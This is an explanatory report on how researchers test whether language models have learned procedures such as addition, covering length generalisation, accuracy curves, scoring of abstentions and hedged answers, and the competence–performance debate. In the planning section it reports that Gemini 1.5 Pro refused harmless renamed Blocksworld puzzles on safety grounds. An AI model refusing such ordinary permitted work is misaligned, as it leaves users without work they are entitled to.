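# Testing whether a model understands a concept: performance beyond the training distribution and the scoring of refusals

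## What the test measures and the terms it uses

Researchers often want to know whether an artificial system has learned a general concept, such as addition or sorting, or only the answers to cases in its training data. They usually test this by giving the system inputs larger than any in that data and plotting how often it is right at each size. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce a reply piece by piece. Nearly all of them use a neural-network design called the transformer. Researchers favour addition as a test case because anyone can check the answer and the numbers can be any length.

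### Two ways to add

Two systems could add three-digit numbers without a mistake in different ways. One could look up each answer in a table that lists the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of the 900 three-digit numbers. The other could use the method children learn at school, adding the digits column by column from the right, writing down the last digit of each total, and carrying a one to the next column when the total is ten or more.

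A four-digit sum such as 4,786 + 1,358 can distinguish the column adder from the table, which no three-digit sum can do. The column adder starts with 6 + 8 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1. Then 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, so it writes 4 and carries 1 again. Next, 7 + 3 + 1 = 11, so it writes 1 and carries 1. Finally, 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which makes the answer 6,144. The table has no row for this pair, so its output depends on how its builder handled missing rows. It may return nothing, or it may use only the last three digits of each number, look up 786 + 358, and return 1,144, which is 5,000 too low.

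A bigger table still fails on numbers longer than those it covers. Adding all pairs of four-digit numbers takes 81 million more rows, and each extra digit multiplies that count by a hundred. The column adder needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying, however long the numbers are.

Trained networks can split in a similar way. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists, usually of 16 numbers. All the networks had perfect measured accuracy at the training length. But they settled on one of two internal solutions, depending on the random values from which training started, and only one solution stayed almost perfect on longer lists. The parallel with the table is loose, because the networks that failed on long lists also could not sort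 a short list made by shuffling consecutive integers. Such lists are so rare among random draws that the failure did not show up in the accuracy figure. In longer lists drawn from the same range, numbers close in value become common, and the weakness starts to affect accuracy. So the longer lists partly exposed a weakness that a carefully chosen short list would also have exposed.

Addition shows the same spread between training runs. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), ten runs trained on sums of up to 40 digits all reached a training error close to zero, but their accuracy on longer sums differed widely. A real model may also behave only partly like a lookup table. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that small models in the open Qwen2.5 family did clearly better on arithmetic problems that appeared in the training text, as a lookup table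 would. The larger models depended less on having seen the problem, and their errors were concentrated in problems that involve carrying.

### What "understands addition" becomes in a test

Nobody can observe understanding directly, and correct answers to familiar sums don't demonstrate it, since a lookup table can give those too. Researchers therefore test a prediction that can fail: a system that has learned addition will correctly answer sums it was not trained on, including much longer ones. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a demanding version of this prediction, that a system that has learned to add 16-digit numbers should be able to add numbers of 100, 1,000 or even a million digits. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) give the more modest example of training on 10-digit sums and testing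 on 20-digit ones, and they take the result as an indication of whether the model has learned the correct algorithm.

The test can support claims only about whether a system has a procedure, which leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by understanding. A system can pass without connecting 7 + 5 with putting two heaps of stones together, explaining why a carried one is worth ten, or noticing that a question about train fares calls for addition. A pocket calculator with a long enough display would pass, though few people would credit it with understanding. A bookkeeper who can explain carrying might still fail by losing her place halfway through a thousand-digit sum.

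An *out-of-distribution input* is a kind of input that appears rarely or never in the training data. It need not be larger than the training inputs. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) describes a small network that was trained only on one-digit and three-digit sums and failed on both two-digit and four-digit sums.

*Length generalisation* is a narrower term for staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tests this by training networks on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, then giving them sums at lengths from 20 to 60. A network gets credit only if its complete answer is right, including the marker that ends it. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), large jumps in length remain difficult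 to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning. Researchers working with small networks like these know the longest training input, but outsiders testing a commercial model generally do not.

A *genuine algorithm*, such as column addition, is a procedure whose steps give the right answer for every input size. A *heuristic* is a shortcut that gives right answers on common inputs and fails on others. Suppose a system decides whether to carry into a column by checking only whether the two digits in the column to its right add up to ten or more, ignoring anything carried into that column. This works for 4,786 + 1,358 but gives 602 instead of 702 for 467 + 235. The tens digits, 6 and 3, add up to only 9, so the shortcut carries nothing into the hundreds, but the one carried from the units brings the tens to 10. With random digits, the shortcut is right on about 91 per cent of three-digit sums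 and about 40 per cent of twenty-digit sums. An examiner who tested only sums of up to three digits might think the system was doing column addition with occasional mistakes.

Two more terms, both from linguistics, help prevent that confusion. *Competence* is what a system knows how to do, and *performance* is what it produces on a given occasion. The bookkeeper has the competence to add thousand-digit numbers but may still perform badly. Tests measure only performance, so any claim about competence is an inference, and people who agree on all the data can still disagree about what to infer from it.

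### The accuracy curve

An *accuracy curve* plots the share of correct answers against the size of the input. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google drew such curves for a group of widely used models. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random pairs of numbers, asked each model for only the sum, and counted the exact matches. That makes 10,000 sums per model but only 100 per point on the curve. At a true accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error of a single point is 3 percentage points, so small rises and dips in the curve are weak evidence of a real change in accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), which plots addition accuracy for four models with at most 100 sums per length, accordingly puts an error bar on each point.

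Published curves come in a few typical shapes.

- Some are level. Patriota (2024), in *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer*, reported 100 per cent accuracy on numbers of up to 1,000 digits after training on two-digit numbers with specially designed examples. A network that Zhou and colleagues trained to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers was still close to perfect at 100.
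- Others decline slowly. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), the accuracy of a DeepSeek model and of the Flash version of Google's Gemini falls along a smooth curve as the numbers lengthen.
- A sudden drop is typical of small networks trained from scratch. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, a network trained on sums of up to seven digits could not do eight.
- The rest are irregular. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that its curve rises and dips, especially at longer lengths. Gemini Pro's errors on plain addition, in *A model of errors in transformers*, follow no smooth curve at all.

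The commercial models behind these examples date from 2025 or earlier, so the curves illustrate possible shapes rather than the current state of the art. A curve also describes the performance of the whole system, including any tools the model can use, and not only the network. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, its curve was nearly flat because the model usually wrote a short program to do the sum. The remaining errors came from replies in which it skipped the program or miscopied the result.

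### Replies that give no answer

A reply can be right, wrong or an *abstention*, which in this report means a reply that commits to no answer. The stored table abstains when it returns nothing. A language model abstains when it refuses, writes "I don't know", or sets out a method but stops before the end. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three outcomes in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, whose grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted.

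Some replies don't fit neatly into one category. An unfinished solution doesn't commit to an answer, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) counts empty and cut-off replies from the answering model as errors. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats abstention as a spectrum and includes partial cases, such as a reply that declines to answer and then suggests what the answer might be.

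That last reply is a *hedged answer*, a reply that qualifies its answer or gives several, so that it is unclear what the model commits to. Depending on the grader, similar hedged answers can be marked correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader in *AI-rithmetic* looks for the right number anywhere in the reply, so it accepts "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" when the sum is 1234. In SimpleQA, a reply that names the right footballer and tentatively adds a second is incorrect. In *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the same question set, the grader is instructed to mark a list of candidates as not attempted unless the reply settles on one of them.

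Counting every hedged answer as an abstention would be a mistake. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0 per cent of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2 per cent of unhedged ones. A hedge is therefore some indication of error, but over a third of hedged answers were right, and three quarters of all wrong answers were unhedged.

Once a grader has sorted the replies, a few simple measures describe the result. Let $C$ be the number of correct answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $A$ the number of abstentions, with $N = C + W + A$ questions in all. Ordinary accuracy is $C/N$. The other measures are:

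- *coverage*, the share of questions on which the model commits to an answer: $(C + W)/N$
- *selective accuracy*, the share of correct answers among the questions it answered: $C/(C + W)$
- *not-wrong rate*, the share of replies that are either correct or abstentions: $(C + A)/N$

SimpleQA calls selective accuracy "correct given attempted", and Wen and colleagues call it "reliable accuracy" in their survey. Terven and colleagues report selective risk, the error rate among answers given, which is one minus selective accuracy. Accuracy is coverage multiplied by selective accuracy, so a low accuracy can come from giving many wrong answers or from answering few questions.

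An example in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely the measures can differ. A cautious system answers 5 per cent of the questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, while a bold one answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right. The table compares them with two commercial models from *SimpleQA Verified* and a system that never answers. The not-wrong rates are calculated from the other figures.

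| System | Source | Coverage | Accuracy | Selective accuracy | Not-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious system | Zhang and colleagues | 5% | 4.95% | 99% | 99.95% |
| Bold system | Zhang and colleagues | 80% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Haas and colleagues | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Haas and colleagues | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| Never answers | by definition | 0% | 0% | undefined | 100% |

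Gemini 2.5 Pro scores far higher than Claude Opus 4 on accuracy, far lower on not-wrong rate, and about the same on selective accuracy. The results differ because the measures treat abstentions differently. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an abstention is neither correct nor incorrect, but any single score over all the questions has to give it some value. Accuracy counts it as a wrong answer, and the not-wrong rate counts it as a right one.

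The same choice determines the shape of a curve. Suppose the stored table returns nothing for any pair it does not hold. Its accuracy, plotted from three digits upwards, starts at 100 per cent and falls to zero at four digits, but its not-wrong rate stays at 100 per cent at every length, exactly like the column adder's. Drawing a conclusion from such a plot requires deciding what the shape of a curve shows about whether the model understands addition, and how to score a reply without an answer.

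## The view that falling accuracy shows the concept was not learned

The most direct reading of a falling accuracy curve is that the model never learned the concept. For addition, the argument runs as follows.

1. Column addition is the same procedure at every size.
2. Anyone who has the procedure can apply it at any size, given enough time and paper.
3. The model's accuracy falls as the numbers get longer.
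4. So the model does not have the procedure, and its right answers on short sums come from something else.

Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, used multiplication to argue for this view in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024). He said that a high-school student who has learned to multiply nine-digit numbers can easily multiply ten-digit numbers, "demonstrating a grasp of the underlying principles rather than mere memorization", but that a language model trained on numbers of up to nine digits typically cannot.

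Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argues the same point by comparing a language model with a pocket calculator. *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* claimed almost 100 per cent accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic for MathGLM, a model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. In *Math is hard* (2023), Marcus pointed to the paper's multiplication results. MathGLM got 85.16 per cent of five-digit problems right, compared with 5.43 per cent for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew. Marcus added a column to the paper's table for a calculator, which would score 100 per cent at every size because its makers gave it an algorithm for multiplication. The large language model, he wrote, "never induces such an algorithm."

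Marcus thinks the model gets its right answers by generalising from similarity, and so does best on problems in or near its training set. He and the psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in the early 1990s. They argued that children learn irregular English past tenses by similarity but regular ones by an abstract rule, and that the neural networks of the time could not learn such a rule.

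The third premise is the easiest to check. Even at 20 digits, most of the models Bie and colleagues tested on addition made a noticeable number of errors. It is harder to show that the missing procedure explains the fall in accuracy, but several experiments provide relevant evidence.

### Experiments on small tasks, 2022 and 2023

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. They still matter because the researchers controlled the training examples.

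One early explanation for falling accuracy was that the models were too small. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that the largest version of GPT-3 was reliable on two-digit arithmetic, usually right on three digits, and right only some of the time on four and five. A version with about a thirteenth as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got only half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right. A still larger model might therefore have been accurate on longer numbers.

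Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether model size helps with length generalization. They fine-tuned (further trained) four versions of Google's LaMDA model, with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters, on two tasks. The first was parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Starting at "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1 gives the right answer for a string of any length. The training strings had 10 to 21 digits and the test strings had 3 to 40. The second task was to work out the final value of a variable in a short program. The training programs had lengths of 3 to 8 and the test programs went up to 19.

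All four models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly at longer ones. The 64-billion-parameter model did about as badly as the smallest.

In a more revealing variation on the parity task, Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 digits and varied only the number of ones, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in the test. Accuracy was 100 per cent inside the training range and no better than guessing outside it. String length can't explain the failure, because it didn't change. The model tended to give one answer for strings with few ones and the other for strings with many, so adding a single one could move its accuracy from near zero to near 100 per cent. Anil and colleagues infer that the model judged the total number of ones all at once and did not go through the string switching between odd and even. Judging the total this way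 is much like using the stored table of sums.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on multiplication. Without further training, ChatGPT got 55 per cent of three-digit by three-digit problems right and GPT-4 got 59 per cent. To find out whether the models only lacked training on such problems, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications of numbers with at most four digits. It became nearly perfect on the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy dropped sharply on others. Training it to write out the working did not fix this, and neither did continuing for 420,000 training steps, at a cost of 50,000 dollars, in the hope that a general solution would eventually appear.

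To see what the successes had in common, Dziri and colleagues then broke each multiplication into a graph of small calculations, such as multiplying two digits or carrying. They checked how often each calculation, together with everything that feeds into it, had appeared in the training data. These pieces had appeared much more often when they came from problems the model got right than from problems it got wrong. They conclude that the model matches pieces of computation it has seen before and does not work through the problem systematically. The evidence is a correlation, though, and some pieces may be both common and easy.

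The written working gives a more direct clue. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, which Dziri and colleagues describe as unseen in training, 82.3 per cent of the correct final answers followed working with at least one mistake. A teacher who saw this in a pupil's work would suspect that the answers came from somewhere else. With a language model, it is also possible that the written working did not produce the answer. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the internal activity that could show which parts of the text the model was using.

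*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues from results like this that a correct output is not evidence that a model applied a rule. It cites similar findings from ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, where models that produced the right final grid often failed the steps that should have led to it.

Dziri and colleagues also found that when a value in the working was wrong, the model had usually carried out a step correctly on a wrong earlier value. They take this to mean that models can do single steps but cannot put them together. The finding fits that conclusion less well than they suggest, because a bookkeeper who miscopied one digit and then added perfectly would produce the same pattern of errors.

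### Longer plans, renamed objects and impossible goals

The argument also applies to planning. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the solver must turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, moving one block at a time. One procedure works for any number of blocks: put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model designed to reason at length before answering, on PlanBench, a set of planning tests that includes Blocksworld. On 600 problems with three to five blocks, which need plans of 2 to 16 steps, o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent. The best earlier model had solved 62.6 per cent. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.63 per cent, and most of the problems it solved needed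 fewer than 28 steps. Marcus, in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, cites this drop and similar ones in multiplication, and again notes that a calculator would score 100 per cent on the multiplications.

Another test kept the problems the same size but changed the words. In Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", and a block sitting on another becomes an object that "craves" another. The logic is unchanged, so a solver following the stated rules should do almost as well. The share of problems o1-preview solved fell to 52.8 per cent, and to 37.3 per cent when random strings of characters replaced the words. None of the earlier models reached 5 per cent on the Mystery version. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems on safety grounds, so Valmeekam and colleagues left its score blank.

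Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It correctly called 27 per cent of them unsolvable, produced a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54 per cent, and returned a dot or an "empty plan" for the other 19 per cent. They marked the empty plans wrong, since an empty plan is correct only when the blocks are already in place. A grader who treated them as abstentions would count 46 per cent of the replies as not wrong. When random strings replaced the words in the problems, the model identified only 16 per cent of the impossible goals and called 11.5 per cent of the solvable problems impossible.

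The drop on longer plans has at least two possible causes besides a missing procedure. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped how much reasoning o1-preview could do on each problem, which may have lowered its scores. The wording may also have contributed, since the sample prompts give the short problems in plain English and the longer ones in a formal planning notation, and earlier language models had done better in plain English.

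The 2024 scores are out of date. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97 per cent over four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, without the extra planning system that the study was testing. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and reached the conclusion stated in its title. The 2024 results therefore describe o1-preview and earlier models, and do not show a permanent limit on language models.

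### State tracking at twice the training length

More recent evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) studied state tracking, which means keeping a record up to date as new information arrives. The networks' main task was to add a sequence of numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 5, the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 gives the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. With a modulus of 2, the task is parity again.

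Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a transformer with two recurrent networks, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a dense state-space model. A transformer has access to the whole sequence at every step. A recurrent network processes one number at a time and keeps only a fixed-size summary of the earlier ones, which it must update at each step. They call this tendency to work step by step an "induction bias", after the step in a mathematical proof by induction.

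The training took one of three forms.

- Under *outcome supervision*, the network learned to give only the final total.
- Under *chain-of-thought supervision*, it read the whole sequence and then wrote out every running total.
- Under *aligned chain-of-thought supervision*, it gave each running total as soon as it read the corresponding number.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested each network on sequences twice as long as the longest in its training data. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy.

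| Supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | about 0 | from 0 to 1, best with small moduli | from 0 to 1, best with small moduli |
| Chain of thought | about 0 | mostly about 0, at best 0.18 | about 0 |
| Aligned chain of thought | about 0 | about 1 in most settings | about 1 |

The transformer's zeros have different explanations. Under outcome supervision, it learned the task only for the smallest moduli and shortest sequences, so in most settings it had no learned ability to extend to longer ones. Chain-of-thought supervision gives a much fairer test. The transformer needed only about 1,700 examples to learn sums of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, but its accuracy on 40 numbers was no better than chance. With aligned supervision, it needed about two million examples to learn the same task, and its accuracy on 40 numbers was again no better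 than chance.

For the recurrent networks, success depended on the form of supervision. The LSTM's few low scores under aligned supervision came in settings it had not learned even at the training lengths. Its results were less predictable under outcome supervision. For example, it could learn parity on strings of up to 30 digits but scored only 0.02 at 60. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that memory was the obstacle under chain-of-thought supervision, because the network had to hold the entire sequence in its summary before writing the first total. Even a person who adds well would have the same trouble if asked to add a long list after hearing it once, without taking notes.

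The study also looked for a shared procedure without using long test sequences at all. If a network learns one procedure for every length, examples of one length should help it with the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this with a sharing factor:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

Here $N_n$ is the number of examples a network needs to learn sequences of length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number one network needs to learn every length from 2 to $L$. A factor well above 1 suggests a shared procedure, while a factor near 1 suggests a separate solution for each length. For the transformer under chain-of-thought supervision on sums modulo 5, the factor was 0.28, meaning that one network for all lengths needed more than three times as many examples as a set of separate networks, one for each length.

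Across the study, sharing factors were high where models succeeded on longer sequences and low where they failed. This supports the conclusion that the transformer lacked a general procedure, without assuming anything about how well it would carry one out on longer inputs. However, the sharing factor measures what learning requires, so it is indirect evidence about what the trained network does. The transformer was also tiny, with six layers, and had no training on ordinary text.

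### If execution is not perfect

The second premise, that anyone who has the procedure can apply it at any size, is true only of someone who never makes a mistake. Suppose a bookkeeper knows column addition but gets one column in a thousand wrong. Her *per-step error*, the chance that she carries out any one step wrongly, is 0.1 per cent. If her mistakes are independent and she never catches them, her accuracy falls from 99 per cent on ten-digit sums to about 37 per cent on thousand-digit sums, even though she has the procedure.

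Dziri and colleagues proved a general version of this themselves. Suppose a task combines the results of $n$ independent steps, each with per-step error $\varepsilon$, and let $c$ be the largest chance that wrong intermediate results still lead to the right final answer. Then accuracy is below

$$c + (1-c)(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

As $n$ grows, this bound falls towards $c$, which is small for a task such as multiplication. They present the proof as a reason to expect transformers to fail on complex problems, and note that it covers any system that makes occasional errors, which includes the bookkeeper. The proof gives a good reason to expect a language model's accuracy to fall, but since accuracy would also fall for a system that has the procedure and makes occasional errors, the fall alone cannot show that the model lacks the procedure.

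Marcus has replied to the objection that people make mistakes too. He did so in the dispute over Apple's 2025 experiments with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he concedes that many people fail the puzzle with eight discs, but says that this is why people invented computers and calculators. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he adds that calculators don't make arithmetical errors and that we have every right to expect machines to do things we can't.

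Demanding a calculator's accuracy is reasonable for a machine that will run a payroll, but it tests whether the model is reliable rather than whether it has the procedure. A bookkeeper would also fail by that standard. A calculator has the right procedure and carries it out almost perfectly, so comparing a model with one can't show whether the model lacks the procedure or fails to carry it out reliably.

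The second premise also depends on the solver being able to read the problem and having enough paper to work it out. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) points out that a test with longer numbers requires a model both to represent a longer number and to apply the addition procedure to it. A model could fail because it loses track of which digit is in which column. The problem remains in the paper's own experiments, where training improved the model's internal representation of numbers but accuracy still collapsed on longer sums.

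Even if we don't assume perfect execution, falling accuracy shows that the model lacks at least one of three things: a general procedure, reliable execution, or enough room to work. To show that it lacks the procedure, a critic needs evidence that execution errors and lack of room don't explain the fall.

The size of the drop can provide some of that evidence. A constant per-step error cannot explain all of o1-preview's drop. Such an error would produce the largest drop if every short plan took only 2 steps and every long plan took 40. In that case, an error rate that gives 97.8 per cent accuracy on the short plans would give about 64 per cent on the long ones, but the model scored 23.63 per cent. So either its errors per step became more common on larger problems, or something else lowered its accuracy, such as the suspected cap on its reasoning.

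Step-by-step records are better evidence, and Anil and colleagues had them for parity. When they fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the running result after each digit, errors per step rose abruptly on strings longer than those in training. The models made mistakes even in the early steps, at positions they had handled correctly in shorter strings. A model that had learned the procedure but made occasional mistakes at a steady rate would do the early steps equally well in long and short strings. Occasional mistakes therefore don't explain the failure, and the conclusion that the models had not learned a general procedure looks sound.

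By contrast, the per-step error of a larger LaMDA model, with 128 billion parameters, stayed roughly constant from one step to the next. Anil and colleagues presented parity to this model as a story about people flipping a coin, and included a few short worked examples in every prompt, both during fine-tuning and in the test. The model's accuracy on whole problems would still fall as they got longer, so anyone judging by that decline alone would conclude that it had not learned the procedure either.

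## The view that falling accuracy shows slips and limits, not missing understanding

People who reject the argument from falling accuracy accept that accuracy falls but deny that this shows the model lacks the procedure. On their view, a model can have a general method for adding and still get long sums wrong because it makes slips, runs out of space, skips steps or replies in a form the grader does not accept. The large LaMDA model whose error rate per step stayed steady is the kind of case they mean.

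### From Chomsky to comparisons of people and machines

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in the 1960s. Most people immediately understand "The cat that the dog chased ran away" but get lost in "The cat that the dog that the boy fed chased ran away." The longer sentence is also grammatical and applies the same rule one more time, but linguists don't conclude that English speakers lack the rule. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the usual explanation that long and convoluted sentences demand more working memory than people have. He contrasts this with an English speaker listening to Mandarin, who lacks the knowledge to understand it.

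Psychologists who study infants rely on the same distinction. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, as if they had expected it to fall. They also drop their toys, which could look like ignorance of gravity, but Firestone suggests they may simply have poor control of their hands.

He argues that researchers should take the same care with machines and proposes three ways to make a comparison fair. They can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. His cases come from image recognition, but the advice also applies to arithmetic. A language model that must reply with only the sum, with no room for working, is in much the same position as a person adding in her head, so it would be unfair to compare it with a person who has pencil and paper.

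### How people do on larger numbers

People also make more errors, and answer more slowly, as numbers grow. Psychologists call this the problem-size effect (*Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic*). *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, a large study of simple sums, gives the expected error rate for an addition as 1.6 per cent plus 0.071 percentage points times the product of the two numbers. That comes to about 2 per cent for 2 + 3 and 5.6 per cent for 7 + 8. In *Arithmetic in two languages*, bilingual adults judged whether simple multiplications were correct. They were right on 97.45 per cent of the small problems and 80.53 per cent of the large ones, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

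Most adults recall the answers to problems this small instead of working them out, so these figures are weak evidence about how people carry out a procedure. Longer numbers make a better comparison. In *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, people were less accurate when a sum contained a two-digit number than when it had only single digits. *Do Exact Calculation and Computation Estimation Reflect the Same Skills?* tested multi-digit multiplication. Accuracy improved between the fourth and fifth years of school, then stayed the same up to adulthood, barely reaching 70 per cent. Deng's high-school student, who goes easily from nine-digit to ten-digit multiplication, may be rarer than he assumes.

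People would not count as having the procedure either if they were held to the same standard as the model. Few of us would accept that, so the standard is too strict for machines as well. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for this bias of scoring other systems against an inflated picture of what people can do.

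The human data support only this limited conclusion. They don't show that models fail for the same reasons as people, and they include no human curve up to 100 digits to compare with those Bie and colleagues drew. The 70 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. The study suggests that adults are out of practice because they use calculators, and someone out of practice may have forgotten part of the method as well as applying it carelessly.

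### Failing with the procedure intact

At least four things can make a system fail at a procedure it has.

Slips are the most familiar kind of error people make on tasks they understand. *Number perseveration in healthy subjects* reports a test in which 300 healthy people were asked to add a series of numbers totalling 4,100. Only 23 per cent gave that answer, and 61 per cent said 5,000. A well-known puzzle with the same total and the same common mistake runs 1,000, 40, 1,000, 30, 1,000, 20, 1,000, 10. Just before the last number, the total is 4,090. Adding 10 should carry a one into the hundreds, but many people carry it into the thousands. The participants had normal memory spans, and those with longer spans did no better, so limited memory does not seem to be the cause. Presumably nearly all of them could have added 4,090 and 10 on paper.

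A shortage of working space causes another kind of failure. The study of mental addition that compared one-digit and two-digit numbers also had people add while doing a memory task. Accuracy was highest when they only had to add, lower with an easy memory task and lowest with a hard one, though the extra task took away none of their knowledge of addition. Language models depend on working space in a similar way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up numbers in a list and add them. When they had to answer immediately, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. Without further training, they could add considerably more when they were allowed to write out their working.

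People also skip steps to save effort, and models sometimes appear to do the same. The best-known example comes from a 2025 exchange on an internet forum. One participant had claimed that a system that has read all of human literature and still can't multiply numbers longer than 13 digits has no understanding of multiplication. Another tried a 13-digit multiplication, which takes 169 single-digit products by the school method, on o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning setting. He asked it to explain a basic multiplication algorithm and then carry it out. The model explained the algorithm, remarked that doing all the steps would take a long time, and gave a wrong product. When he told it to follow the algorithm even if that was time-consuming, it did so and got the right answer.

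This is one anecdote, and nobody in the exchange counted successes over repeated trials, so the second attempt might have gone better by luck. A third participant reported similar behaviour from DeepSeek's r1, which looked for a shortcut in the numbers. He suggested that training on mathematical puzzles, where brute force is usually the wrong approach, had made this reasonable to try. The man who ran the o3-mini test saw a problem with his own defence of the model. When he estimates a product in his head, he knows the result is inexact. If the model took its estimate for the exact product, one could call that a misunderstanding of multiplication. If the first reply had ended with the remark about time, it would have been an abstention and counted as a success under the not-wrong rate.

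Lastly, the format of a task can hide what a system can do. Some image-recognition networks label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which is less strange given that they must always choose from a fixed list of labels. Firestone describes an experiment in which he and Zhou put people under the same restriction, and the participants' choices agreed with the network's more often than chance would predict. In arithmetic, a strict grader can have a similar effect. Sinha and colleagues required a bare number between two answer markers, and one small model, Qwen3-8B, often wrote a whole calculation there, such as "39 + 51 = 90". They counted these replies as errors because the test did not allow working. Alex Lawsen made a related complaint about Apple's puzzle experiments when he asked models for a program instead of a full list of moves.

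### A test that supplies the plan

In most experiments, the model has to work out what to do and then do it, so a failure could come from either step. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by giving models everything they needed to know, so that they only had to carry out the task.

Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model received a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model got one word from the list and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total without writing any working. The words determined which numbers to add, so the model had nothing to plan, and the list contained all the facts it needed. Each model completed 100 such conversations.

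All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of the conversations.

The decline is too steep to be explained by a small, constant chance of error. A model that got 99 per cent of steps right would still make no mistakes in 68 turns more than half the time. Sinha and colleagues therefore measured accuracy turn by turn, checking each new total against the model's own previous total so that an early mistake did not make all the later answers wrong. Accuracy on single turns still fell as the conversation went on.

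They considered whether accuracy fell because the conversation grew longer or because the model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To tell these apart, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100, but the smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so length has some effect. Accuracy fell in both large and small models as the share of wrong answers rose.

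Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from the way language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. A bookkeeper who has just found three mistakes on a page would probably take more care, so machine slips only partly resemble human ones.

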